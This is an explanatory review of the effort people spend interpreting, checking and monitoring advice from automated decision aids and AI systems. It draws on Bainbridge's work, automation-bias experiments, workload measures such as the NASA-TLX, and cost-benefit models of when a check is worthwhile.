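# The effort of checking and monitoring AI advice that is hard to verify

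## What a person has to do with a piece of advice

A decision aid is a system that gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use them for prescribing, airlines for spotting faults in flight and power stations for diagnosing faults, and since the spread of language models almost anyone with a phone has one. People adopt them to save effort or catch mistakes, but the advice also creates work. Someone has to read it, check whether it is right and decide what to do about it, which sometimes takes longer than deciding without it.

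Suppose a doctor orders clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a patient with a chest infection. A warning appears on the screen that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug on the patient's medication list, and that the combination can damage muscle. The doctor has to interpret the warning, which means working out what harm it refers to, how likely that harm is and whether it applies at this dose. The doctor also has to check the warning against another source, such as a drug reference or the patient, who may have stopped taking simvastatin months ago without anyone updating the list. Then the doctor has to integrate the answer with everything else they know. This patient is allergic to penicillin, which rules out the obvious alternative, and a short break from a cholesterol drug does little harm. The doctor keeps the antibiotic and pauses the simvastatin, so the original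 order goes through even though the warning was correct and the doctor believed it.

Verification means only checking advice against evidence other than the advice itself. Each check takes time, mental effort and skill. The verification burden is the whole effort of interpreting, checking and integrating advice over a task or a working day.

Integration is the easiest part to overlook, because it leaves no trace on a screen. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a paper about AI systems that sometimes withhold advice, builds a theory around it. In that theory, people who regard themselves as experts already have an opinion, so they have to decide again whether to trust each recommendation. The paper also cites earlier findings that people take less advice from an algorithm when processing it takes more effort. Responsibility adds to the work, because a check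 that has to satisfy a colleague or a court takes longer than one that only has to satisfy the person making it. Software practitioners interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said their effort had moved from producing code to verifying and justifying it. One said, "I need to look through the result line by line," because they were accountable for it.

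### What makes a check hard

Some advice takes a long time to check. Verification complexity is the number of pieces of information a person must find and compare, and how hard that is. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured its effect on 56 engineering students supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, three of the four groups got a diagnosis from an automated aid, which students could test by opening readings from tanks, valves and history graphs. The easiest faults took two readings to confirm, and the hardest also took two interventions in the system to rule out a rival diagnosis. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps on the easy faults and 91.1% on the hard ones. The drop was small, but the students had just had hours of training, and the experimenters had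 explicitly warned them to check.

Other checks need a skill that the user lacks. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials in a university course, uses the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output. A student who can reliably spot the errors in an explanation of entropy probably did not need the explanation. The paper predicts that strong students will benefit from material of uneven quality, while weaker ones will either act on its errors or throw it away.

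Advice is also harder to check when the reasons for it are hidden. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an operator who disagrees with a computer may be unable to trace back through its decisions to find where the disagreement starts. Her remedy was to have the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator could follow, even where a better method existed.

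Sometimes a person finds out late, or never, whether the advice was right. The doctor who pauses the simvastatin will not find out whether it would have harmed this patient's muscles. As Bainbridge observed, people controlling a process by hand often see the result of an action within seconds and correct their own mistakes, but they make the same sorts of mistake in setting up and monitoring automatic equipment when that feedback is missing. Without feedback, a person also has little basis for judging how far to trust the aid next time.

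### Checking once and watching over time

The drug alert is a single recommendation about one order. The facts don't change while the doctor looks them up, and the doctor only has to check them once. Monitoring, by contrast, means looking at an automated process repeatedly to notice when it goes wrong. An anaesthetist has to keep checking a ventilator even after finding that it is working properly. Someone monitoring a process has to decide when to look as well as judge what they see, and looking takes effort even when nothing happens.

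Monitoring also depends on knowledge that goes out of date. Bainbridge described plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to step in doesn't have that time to prepare. Worse, an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

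Language-model agents, which carry out strings of actions by themselves, have brought this older problem into office work. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) contrasts judging one AI recommendation with overseeing a network of agents, where a person has to reconcile conflicting outputs and track intermediate steps. The paper calls the strain of constant checking "verification fatigue."

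People can also accept one-off advice uncritically. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, long associated uncritical use of automation with monitoring, especially when people had several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found the same problem in single tasks, which were typically diagnoses and were hard to verify.

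### Bainbridge and the job of watching

The problem arose in industries that had moved to supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process and a person oversees it. By the early 1980s this was a common way of running chemical plants, power stations and airliners. Engineers often saw the operator as the unreliable part and automated as much of the job as they could. Bainbridge's short paper is about the work that remained for the operator. Operators kept the tasks that designers had not worked out how to automate and gained two new ones, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

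Vigilance experiments going back to the 1940s have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automated plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge remarked that making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from the automation is also hard, since skills fade without use and something unusual is likely to be happening when the operator has to step in. She called the operator's job very boring but very responsible. At one plant she knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

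Her central argument is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgment was too poor to make those decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

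This argument applies most strongly to fast control of a complicated process. It applies much less to the drug alert, because a doctor can look up one interaction in a minute without repeating what the software did. A great deal of advice is easier to check than to produce, so "impossible" is too strong a word for checking it. Bainbridge's paper was also a brief review with no experiment of its own. It does describe a closely relevant one by Ephrath in 1980, in which performance got worse with computer help because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

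### Reliance and the errors that come with it

Reliance means acting on an aid's output, or lack of output, in place of one's own judgment. This is often sensible, but it becomes overreliance when a person accepts wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms next to ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and 12 of the ratings were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% on correctly rated images to 19.8% on wrongly rated ones, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

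Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. For example, a doctor who has already dismissed thirty irrelevant software warnings that day might also dismiss a correct one about simvastatin.

Researchers also sort errors by what the aid did. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* gives the example of an excessive dose that sets off no warning, so nobody responds to it. In a commission error, a person acts on incorrect advice or an incorrect alert, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire alarm.

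In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform simulated flying tasks. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Yet over all 100 events they did better than the students without the aid, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it, judging that it was right in about 82% of cases when the true figure was 94%.

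All these terms describe outcomes, so by their definitions a doctor who never checks the software makes no error if it happens to be right all week. Two other terms, automation bias and complacency, describe conduct. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. Complacency is monitoring automation less often than a stated standard requires, so that failures are noticed late or not at all.

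### Measuring the effort

Cognitive load, or workload, is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. Nobody can observe it directly. The usual instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which NASA's Sandra Hart developed in the 1980s with pencil and paper. A person rates a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They also go through the fifteen possible pairs of scales and pick, from each pair, the one closer to their own idea of workload. The number of picks, from zero to five, is that scale's weight *w*. With ratings *r*, the overall score is

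(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the two methods. The unweighted average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. She also acknowledged that a hard task just before can affect the ratings, and that there is no accepted score above which workload is too high. But the questionnaire can detect strain that performance does not show. People may give very high workload ratings to a dull vigilance task that looks undemanding, which fits Bainbridge's view of monitoring.

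Other critics are harsher. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) cite a count of 68 definitions of mental workload. Their own experiment found little evidence that the NASA-TLX agrees with a rival questionnaire, or that either is sensitive enough for research on computer interfaces. Matthews and colleagues (2019) suggest that such ratings may reflect how people see themselves and be only loosely related to how they process the task. A simpler problem for research on advice is that one score for the whole task cannot separate the effort of checking from the rest of the effort.

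A secondary task measures effort without asking people to rate it. It assumes that people respond more slowly to an unrelated signal when the main task takes up more capacity. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) attached a small vibrating motor to the shoulder or arm of 20 students who were reading computer code. It buzzed every three to five seconds, and the students responded by pressing a button on their thumb. They responded 11.2% more slowly when they had an AI assistant, but their NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly. The method doesn't work well while people are typing, because typing gets in the way of the button. The researchers discarded those moments, which would have raised the measured slowdown to 13.5%. The students also caught nearly every buzz, so the researchers could analyse only how quickly they responded.

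The two measures also disagreed in the life-support simulation, but in the opposite direction. Manzey and colleagues found that students with an aid reported less workload, but their reaction time to an icon on the screen showed no significant difference. The icon appeared only about twice a minute, which may have been too infrequent to detect a change. A claim that an aid "reduces workload" means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

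Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long. The equipment is expensive and needs careful calibration. A person can also look at something without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at their autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong.

Logs of the information a person opens have the same weakness. The life-support simulation kept each reading hidden until a student clicked on it, so the researchers could compare what students opened with what a full check required. Eventually the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen students followed it, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment, with 88 new participants, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right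 after the decision and asked what people had seen. Eleven had followed the wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening every reading they needed, and four of those five could not correctly recall the readings. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log can also miss a check, since a pharmacist who knows the interaction by heart can check the advice without opening anything.

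Task time is the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret, because a person may decide quickly either because the advice was easy to check or because they didn't check it. In the first experiment, students with the most automated aid took 20.9 seconds on average to settle on a correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds for students with the simpler aids. The students with the most automated aid also skipped more of the verification steps on the hardest faults, so they may have saved some of that time by checking less.

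## When a check is worth its cost

Accepting advice without checking it can be reasonable when the advice is usually right and an error would do little harm. The other options are to check the advice first, or to set it aside and do the task alone. The best choice depends on a few quantities, all of which can be expressed in minutes for ordinary office work.

### The rule

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for a sales figure to put in a report, and the figure has a chance *p* of being wrong. If it is wrong and nobody notices, someone will eventually have to spend *L* minutes tracing and correcting everything that depends on it. If the analyst catches the error straight away, fixing it takes only *R* minutes. A check takes *c* minutes and has a chance *d* of revealing an error if there is one.

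An analyst who accepts the figure without looking expects to lose *pL* minutes. One who checks always spends *c*. When the figure is wrong, the check finds the error with probability *d*, at a cost of *R*, and misses it with probability 1 − *d*, at a cost of *L*. The expected total is

*c* + *p*[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

This is less than *pL* exactly when

*p*·*d*·(*L* − *R*) > *c*.

The left side is the average time a check saves, and the right side is the time the check takes. *R* appears because an error caught early still takes some time to deal with, though less than one caught late.

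Suppose the figure has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-minute check finds 80% of errors, an uncaught error wastes an hour, and repairing a caught one takes 20 minutes. The check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × (60 − 20) = 3.2 minutes. That is less than the five minutes it takes, so the analyst should accept the figure unchecked. If an uncaught error wastes two hours, the check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × (120 − 20) = 8 minutes and is worth doing. But if the figure also arrives with no indication of which records it came from, and the same five minutes finds only 30% of errors, the saving falls to 3 minutes. The check is then no longer worth doing, although an error is as likely and wastes as much time as before.

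Doing the task alone also takes time and carries an expected loss from one's own mistakes. Suppose an error would waste two hours and a check finds 80% of errors. An analyst then loses an average of 12 minutes by accepting the aid's figure and 9 by checking it. If the analyst could look the figure up unaided in two minutes, with a 5% chance of getting it wrong, the average loss would be only 8 minutes, so there would be no reason to use the aid. If compiling the figure would take half an hour, the analyst would be much better off using the aid.

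A check can also go wrong by condemning good advice. If the analyst mistakes a fraction *f* of correct figures for errors, and each such mistake wastes *F* minutes, the rule becomes

*p*·*d*·(*L* − *R*) > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*F*.

In the two-hour example, needlessly redoing a tenth of the correct figures at 20 minutes each adds an average of 1.8 minutes to each check, and checking is still worth doing. Redoing a fifth of them adds 3.6 minutes, which is enough to make checking not worthwhile. Because nine figures in ten are correct, the analyst has far more chances to redo a correct figure needlessly than to catch a wrong one, and this imbalance grows as the aid becomes more reliable.

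When checking takes a lot of effort, it can also lead people to ignore good advice. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a researcher deciding whether to use a paper whose author's reputation gives a known chance that it is right. Using a correct result gains *V*, using a wrong one loses *D*, and ignoring the paper gains nothing. If *c* is the effort of checking, a check is worthwhile only when the chance of being right lies between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*. With *V* = 10, *D* = 20 and *c* = 2, that range is 20% to 90%. If *c* rises to 5, it shrinks to 50% to 75%. When *c* is above about 6.7, checking is never worthwhile, so the researcher trusts every paper with more than a two-in-three chance of being right and ignores the rest. Harder checking therefore increases both overreliance and underreliance. Kuhle's main model assumes that checks are infallible, but the range still narrows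 from both sides as *c* rises if checks sometimes miss an error.

### How long to keep looking

People can usually decide how thorough a check should be. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats this as a search problem in which each extra minute has the same chance of turning up an error that is still hidden. If finding an error takes *κ* minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*). Checking is worth starting only if *p* is greater than *κ*/(*L* − *R*), which is the earlier rule applied to a very short check. Above that threshold, the best time to spend is *κ* ln[*p*(*L* − *R*)/*κ*] minutes.

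In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to sort out if it is missed. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. An aid that is wrong 10% of the time justifies about 12 minutes of checking per task, and one that is wrong 1% of the time justifies less than one minute.

A person who follows the formula stops looking when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, whether it started at 10% or at 2%. A better aid therefore saves time but lets just as many errors through, until it is good enough to need no checking. Making errors easier to find does more to reduce the number that get through. The exact result depends on the assumption about search. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the share of errors that got through varied with the quality of the aid.

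The model also estimates how much time a user loses by misjudging *p*. A user who believes an aid is wrong 1% of the time, when it is actually wrong 10% of the time, spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors come to light. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. Measuring *p* also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that an aid's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, a person would have to check 352 of its outputs and find no errors.

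Few people could do that for a chatbot they use for everything. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an estimate that when people use conversation to look for information, almost 90% of utterances contain claims worth checking, which is too many for anyone to check. Having a second AI do the checking lowers *c*, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that the second system may make the same mistakes as the first, which lowers *d* too. In the two-hour example, a one-minute automated check that finds a fifth of the errors saves two minutes, for a net saving of one minute. The analyst's own five-minute check has a net saving of three minutes.

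### When somebody else pays for the error

The analyst may not bear the whole loss. Suppose an uncaught error wastes two hours, but one of them is a colleague's in another department. The analyst's own *L* is then 60 minutes, so the check saves the analyst 3.2 minutes, less than the five it takes. For the company as a whole, it saves 8 minutes and is worth doing. An analyst who skips the check has not reasoned badly and might know quite accurately how often the AI is wrong.

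The doctor with the drug alert is in a similar position, since looking up the interaction takes the doctor's time and any muscle damage happens to the patient. Doctors care about their patients, and a hospital can hold them accountable for the outcome. Both lead the doctor to take some of the patient's harm into account when deciding whether to check, but neither makes the lookup quicker.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, use an AI's result unchecked, or verify that result first. The benefit of verifying has the same form as the rule above. It is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the worker notices, times the net value of redoing the work (its value minus the effort of redoing it), minus the effort of verifying.

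Huang and colleagues give an example in which the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 units from success and loses 6 from failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. Doing the task by hand takes effort, which subtracts 2 units from the worker's payoff and 30% of that amount from the institution's. If the worker cannot spot the AI's errors at all, handing the task over raises the worker's expected payoff from 2.5 to 3.1 but lowers the institution's from 6.9 to 4.9. They also prove that a slight difference in skill at spotting errors can move a worker from careful checking to none, so a manager might get little warning.

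### Mazes, explanations and money

These models assume that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and many people say they do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, 51% said they verify selectively and 11% said they never do. Their reasons included how much the answer mattered and how much they knew about the subject. One participant said they made sure to check material for university essays. But people may check less than they report, so experiments are a better test.

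Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier researchers had found that people accept wrong AI advice about as often with an explanation as without one, and some blamed this on cognitive bias. The team suspected that the explanations in those earlier experiments had taken about as much effort to check as the task itself, so reading them saved no effort.

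Participants had to pick which of four possible exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route from the start to the exit as an explanation. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. They gave no feedback during the main part of the experiment, so that people's opinion of the AI would not keep changing.

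In the first study, the researchers varied the difficulty of the task. Half of the 340 participants worked through 30 small and medium mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions, and the other half worked through 15 large ones. Within each half, some people saw the route highlighted on the maze and others saw only the suggestion. In the second study, 170 new participants got the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which is much more tedious to follow. The researchers compared them with the people who had seen highlights in the first study.

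The third study was designed to make errors on the large mazes as obvious as possible. For 16 new participants, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue from that point on. In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

The table gives the reduction in overreliance for each comparison in the first four studies. The estimates by Vasconcelos and colleagues are in the units of their statistical models, not percentage points. An interval that includes zero means there was no clear effect.

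| Study | Comparison | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small mazes instead of medium, suggestion only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| 1 | Highlighted route instead of none, small mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | Highlighted route instead of none, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | Highlighted route instead of none, large mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | Highlighted route instead of written, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
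| 2 | Highlighted route instead of written, large mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | Route that stops at the wall instead of none | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| 3 | Route that turns blue at the wall instead of none | 41.70 (5.06 to 153.76) |
| 4 | Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | Highlighted route instead of none, with bonuses | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

The figure for the blue route is so large because nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. The written route was no better than no explanation.

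The fifth study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Each of 76 participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for fewer credits with the explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to find the point at which the participant was indifferent. People gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones (interval 5.2 to 28.7), and 18.6 more for a highlighted route than for a written one (9.5 to 27.8).

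Most of this fits the rule, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers recorded people's answers, not whether they checked the advice. A highlighted route might reduce overreliance because more people check, or because the same number check and more of them find the error. Only the first explanation involves a decision about whether checking is worthwhile. The bonus is a clearer test because it raises the stakes without changing the maze's difficulty. Another weakness is that the comparison of written and highlighted routes used groups recruited at different times. Real aids can also seldom highlight their own mistakes, because an aid that could locate them could avoid making them.

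Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help in the medium mazes, but they found no clear effect. They suggest these mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but nobody independently measured the effort of checking, and without such a measure it is easy to explain any result by deciding afterwards how much effort the task took.

### Changing the price of a check

Other experiments have changed the costs more directly. In *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs*, Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) gave 16 people aged 18 to 28 and 16 people aged 65 to 74 a counting task with an imperfect aid. They varied the costs of an error and of verifying, and measured how often people agreed with the aid without counting for themselves. People relied on the aid less when errors cost more, as the rule predicts. According to the abstract, they also relied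 on it more when verification cost less, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Overall, both groups relied on the aid too little, and the older group adjusted less as the costs changed.

A check is harder to justify under time pressure because each minute is more valuable. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people under pressure relied more on an automated face recognition system. The researchers also expected them to accept more of its errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44.4% under high pressure, 45.3% under medium pressure and 31.1% under low pressure. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

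A third approach is to pay people for effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) considers the choice between accepting the AI's answer and working it out alone. Someone who minimises effort should accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least their own chance minus the effort divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. If a person is right 80% of the time, the effort counts as 1 and the difference in value is 10, they should accept an AI that is right only 70% of the time. A bonus for correct independent work can offset the effort. In this example, the bonus would have to be 1/0.8, or 1.25.

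In a test of the idea, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion and confidence level on display. People were typically better than the AI on ten of the photographs, worse on ten, and about equal on ten. A baseline group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen to solve that photograph themselves. The third group earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 available only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

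Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often. The average rate was 50.5% in the baseline group, 13.0% with the uniform bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. These averages give extra weight to participants whose behaviour varied least, which probably exaggerates the drop. With the uniform bonus, for example, the rate was above 15% on each of the three types of photograph, higher than the overall average.

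Accuracy hardly differed between the groups, at 64.3% in the baseline group, 63.2% with the uniform bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs where people had an advantage over the AI. But it also led people to reject the AI more often where the AI was better. People offered the targeted bonus reported a higher workload, and they finished 23.6 photographs on average, compared with 25.4 in the baseline group.

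Some people also collected the bonus without much thought, by choosing to solve the photograph themselves and then entering the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues put the rate of this at 45.4% with the uniform bonus, 31.8% with the targeted one and 17.3% in the baseline group, where it earned nothing and presumably reflected honest agreement. An employer who pays for visible effort would have the same problem, because nobody can tell from the answer alone whether a person confirmed it or copied it.

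### Misjudgment and habit

People may consider the effort of checking and still choose badly because they misjudge that effort. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes people who misjudge how often the AI is right from people who judge this correctly but use the wrong rule for when to follow it. It adds that the mistake may be the researcher's, if participants care about something the experiment doesn't count. Someone who sees only the final decision can't tell these cases apart.

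People misjudge their own skill often enough to matter. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared 127 people using a diagnostic aid with the best possible strategy. The participants consistently fell short, mostly by using the aid too little, and they used it less efficiently as it became more useful. Better information seems to help. In *Adapting to the Algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback on their own performance. They then tended to ignore the algorithm on easy problems and rely on it on hard ones.

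Outside the laboratory that information is scarce, and people may learn the wrong lesson from experience. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered a bonus for the most complete plans. Those who asked for the AI's advice tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned who got advice. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, even though the researchers had deleted an important step from every piece of advice. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

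Warnings may correct this only in part. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring with an AI system, participants who knew that the system had made errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed applicant pages, compared with 48 in the control group. But they spent less time on the main pages at the same level, 121 seconds compared with 234. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had a smaller effect on both times.

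People may also misjudge *c*, because they can't accurately weigh effort they don't feel. In White and colleagues' study, students' slower reactions suggested extra effort that they didn't report.

Alternatively, people may often not weigh the costs and benefits of checking at all. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people short reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant that was sometimes deliberately wrong. In the first experiment, compared with working without the assistant, people were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback improved performance but did not remove the harm from the assistant's wrong answers. People who trusted AI more and who enjoyed thinking less were more likely to follow the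 assistant.

This result is hard to explain by effort alone, since the problems are short and feedback lets people learn that the assistant makes mistakes. But people could still be weighing effort against reward. Someone who responds to payment may still find that a small reward isn't worth the trouble of thinking, and people who dislike thinking have a higher *c*. *Is it auto or manual?* provides similar evidence of a habit. People judged the direction of moving dots and could ask for a recommendation. They asked more often when its accuracy was 80% than when it was 70%, even on easy trials, where they were right about 95% of the time on their own. In a second experiment, the recommendation appeared after 1.8 seconds instead of 2.8. People looked at it more often, as the rule would suggest, but also disagreed with it more often. Response times suggested at least two groups of people, so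 an average may not describe any of them.

The rule is therefore more useful for predicting whether reliance will rise or fall than by how much. Raising the stakes reduced reliance in both Ezer's and Vasconcelos's experiments, although people in one used their aid too little and people in the other accepted too many of its mistakes. The rule also doesn't explain why a check fails when people aren't paying attention. In the life-support simulation, most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, so they had already decided that the check was worth making and had put in most of the effort.

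## How much effort AI advice adds

The rule for when advice is worth checking assumes that we know how many minutes the check takes. This time is difficult to measure, because people often interpret a piece of advice, check it and integrate it within the same few seconds. Researchers therefore measure what they can observe, such as how long a doctor reads before acting or how slowly a programmer reacts to a buzz. Each measure reflects interpreting, checking or integrating more than the other two.

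### Interpreting

Many clinicians answer patients' messages through an online portal, and some health record systems now offer them a reply drafted by a language model. Clinicians can edit the draft or write their own reply, but they have more to read if they look at the draft.

Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, timed 10,679 replies by 122 physicians. One group got AI drafts immediately, another got them later, and 70 physicians never got them. Over the study, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds in the first group, from 25 to 32 in the second, and from 21 to 23 among physicians without drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises the outcome as more time reading, no change in time replying, and longer replies. An increase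 of five seconds per message is small, adding about four minutes of reading a day for a physician who answers 50 messages.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* gives separate times for reading and writing. The figures below, in seconds, are medians, so the reading and writing times do not add up to the total.

| How the clinician replied | Reading before acting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
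| Started from a blank message | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Used the AI draft and kept at least 10% of it | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Used the AI draft and kept less than 10% of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Compared with clinicians who started from a blank message, those who kept a useful part of the AI draft spent 19 seconds longer reading and 14 seconds less writing. The difference in total time was not statistically significant. Those who discarded most of the draft read for just as long and then spent the most time writing. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, and the messages that got unusable drafts may have been harder to answer anyway.

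A chatbot's explanation can be much longer than a draft reply, and the reader may have to compare it with the thing it explains. White and colleagues measured the effect on attention in the experiment with the vibrating motor. Twenty students, all novice programmers, each read six pieces of Java code, about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, they could ask Google's Gemini chatbot anything in a browser on a second screen. After a few minutes of reading, they lost access to the chatbot and answered four multiple-choice questions with the code still visible. Then they rated their workload on the NASA-TLX.

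Students responded to the buzz 11.2% more slowly overall with the chatbot. They were 12.7% slower during reading and still 6.93% slower during the quiz, although nobody had a chatbot by then. The slowdown appeared with short, medium and long code, and students also missed slightly more buzzes with the chatbot.

White and colleagues argue that the chatbot gave students a second task. Besides understanding the code, they had to decide what to ask, read the answer and judge whether it fitted what they saw. The researchers suggest that responses were slower during the quiz, which the second task can't directly explain, because students who relied on the chatbot understood the code less well and had to work more of it out later. About a quarter of the students described letting the AI's explanations replace reading the code, and one said they had "missed a lot of vital information" that way. This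 is plausible, but tiredness from a more demanding reading phase could also have slowed the responses.

The extra effort did not visibly improve quiz scores, which averaged 3.22 out of 4 with the chatbot and 3.23 without it. Students got perfect scores on 50% of the tasks with the chatbot and 58.3% without it, so there was little room for improvement. A chatbot might help more with harder code. Slower responses could also mean that students were more engaged.

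The sample was large enough to detect an overall slowdown of about 6%, so the main result does not look like a chance effect of a small sample. But the sample was too small for finer comparisons. The researchers found no sign that Java experience changed the effect, but only one student had less than a year of experience and only three had five years or more. Professionals who use an assistant built into their code editor might also find it less distracting than a browser on another screen.

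People also have difficulty interpreting AI answers outside the laboratory. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health for signs of this difficulty, namely users repeating an earlier request in similar words or saying that an answer was confusing. In conversations about money, the odds of a repeated request were about twice as high when the user wanted help with complex research, and lower when the user wanted a simple fact.

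Long answers were not always harder to follow. Among short answers, those with a more varied vocabulary tended to prompt fewer repeated requests, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer. These are correlations, and people also repeat a request because the answer was wrong or beside the point. The conversations also don't show when someone gives up without saying anything. They are therefore better evidence of where people struggle than of how much effort they spend.

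### Checking

The most detailed breakdown of time spent checking comes from a study of an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers a task that took them 12 minutes on average. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled each part with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or thinking about a suggestion.

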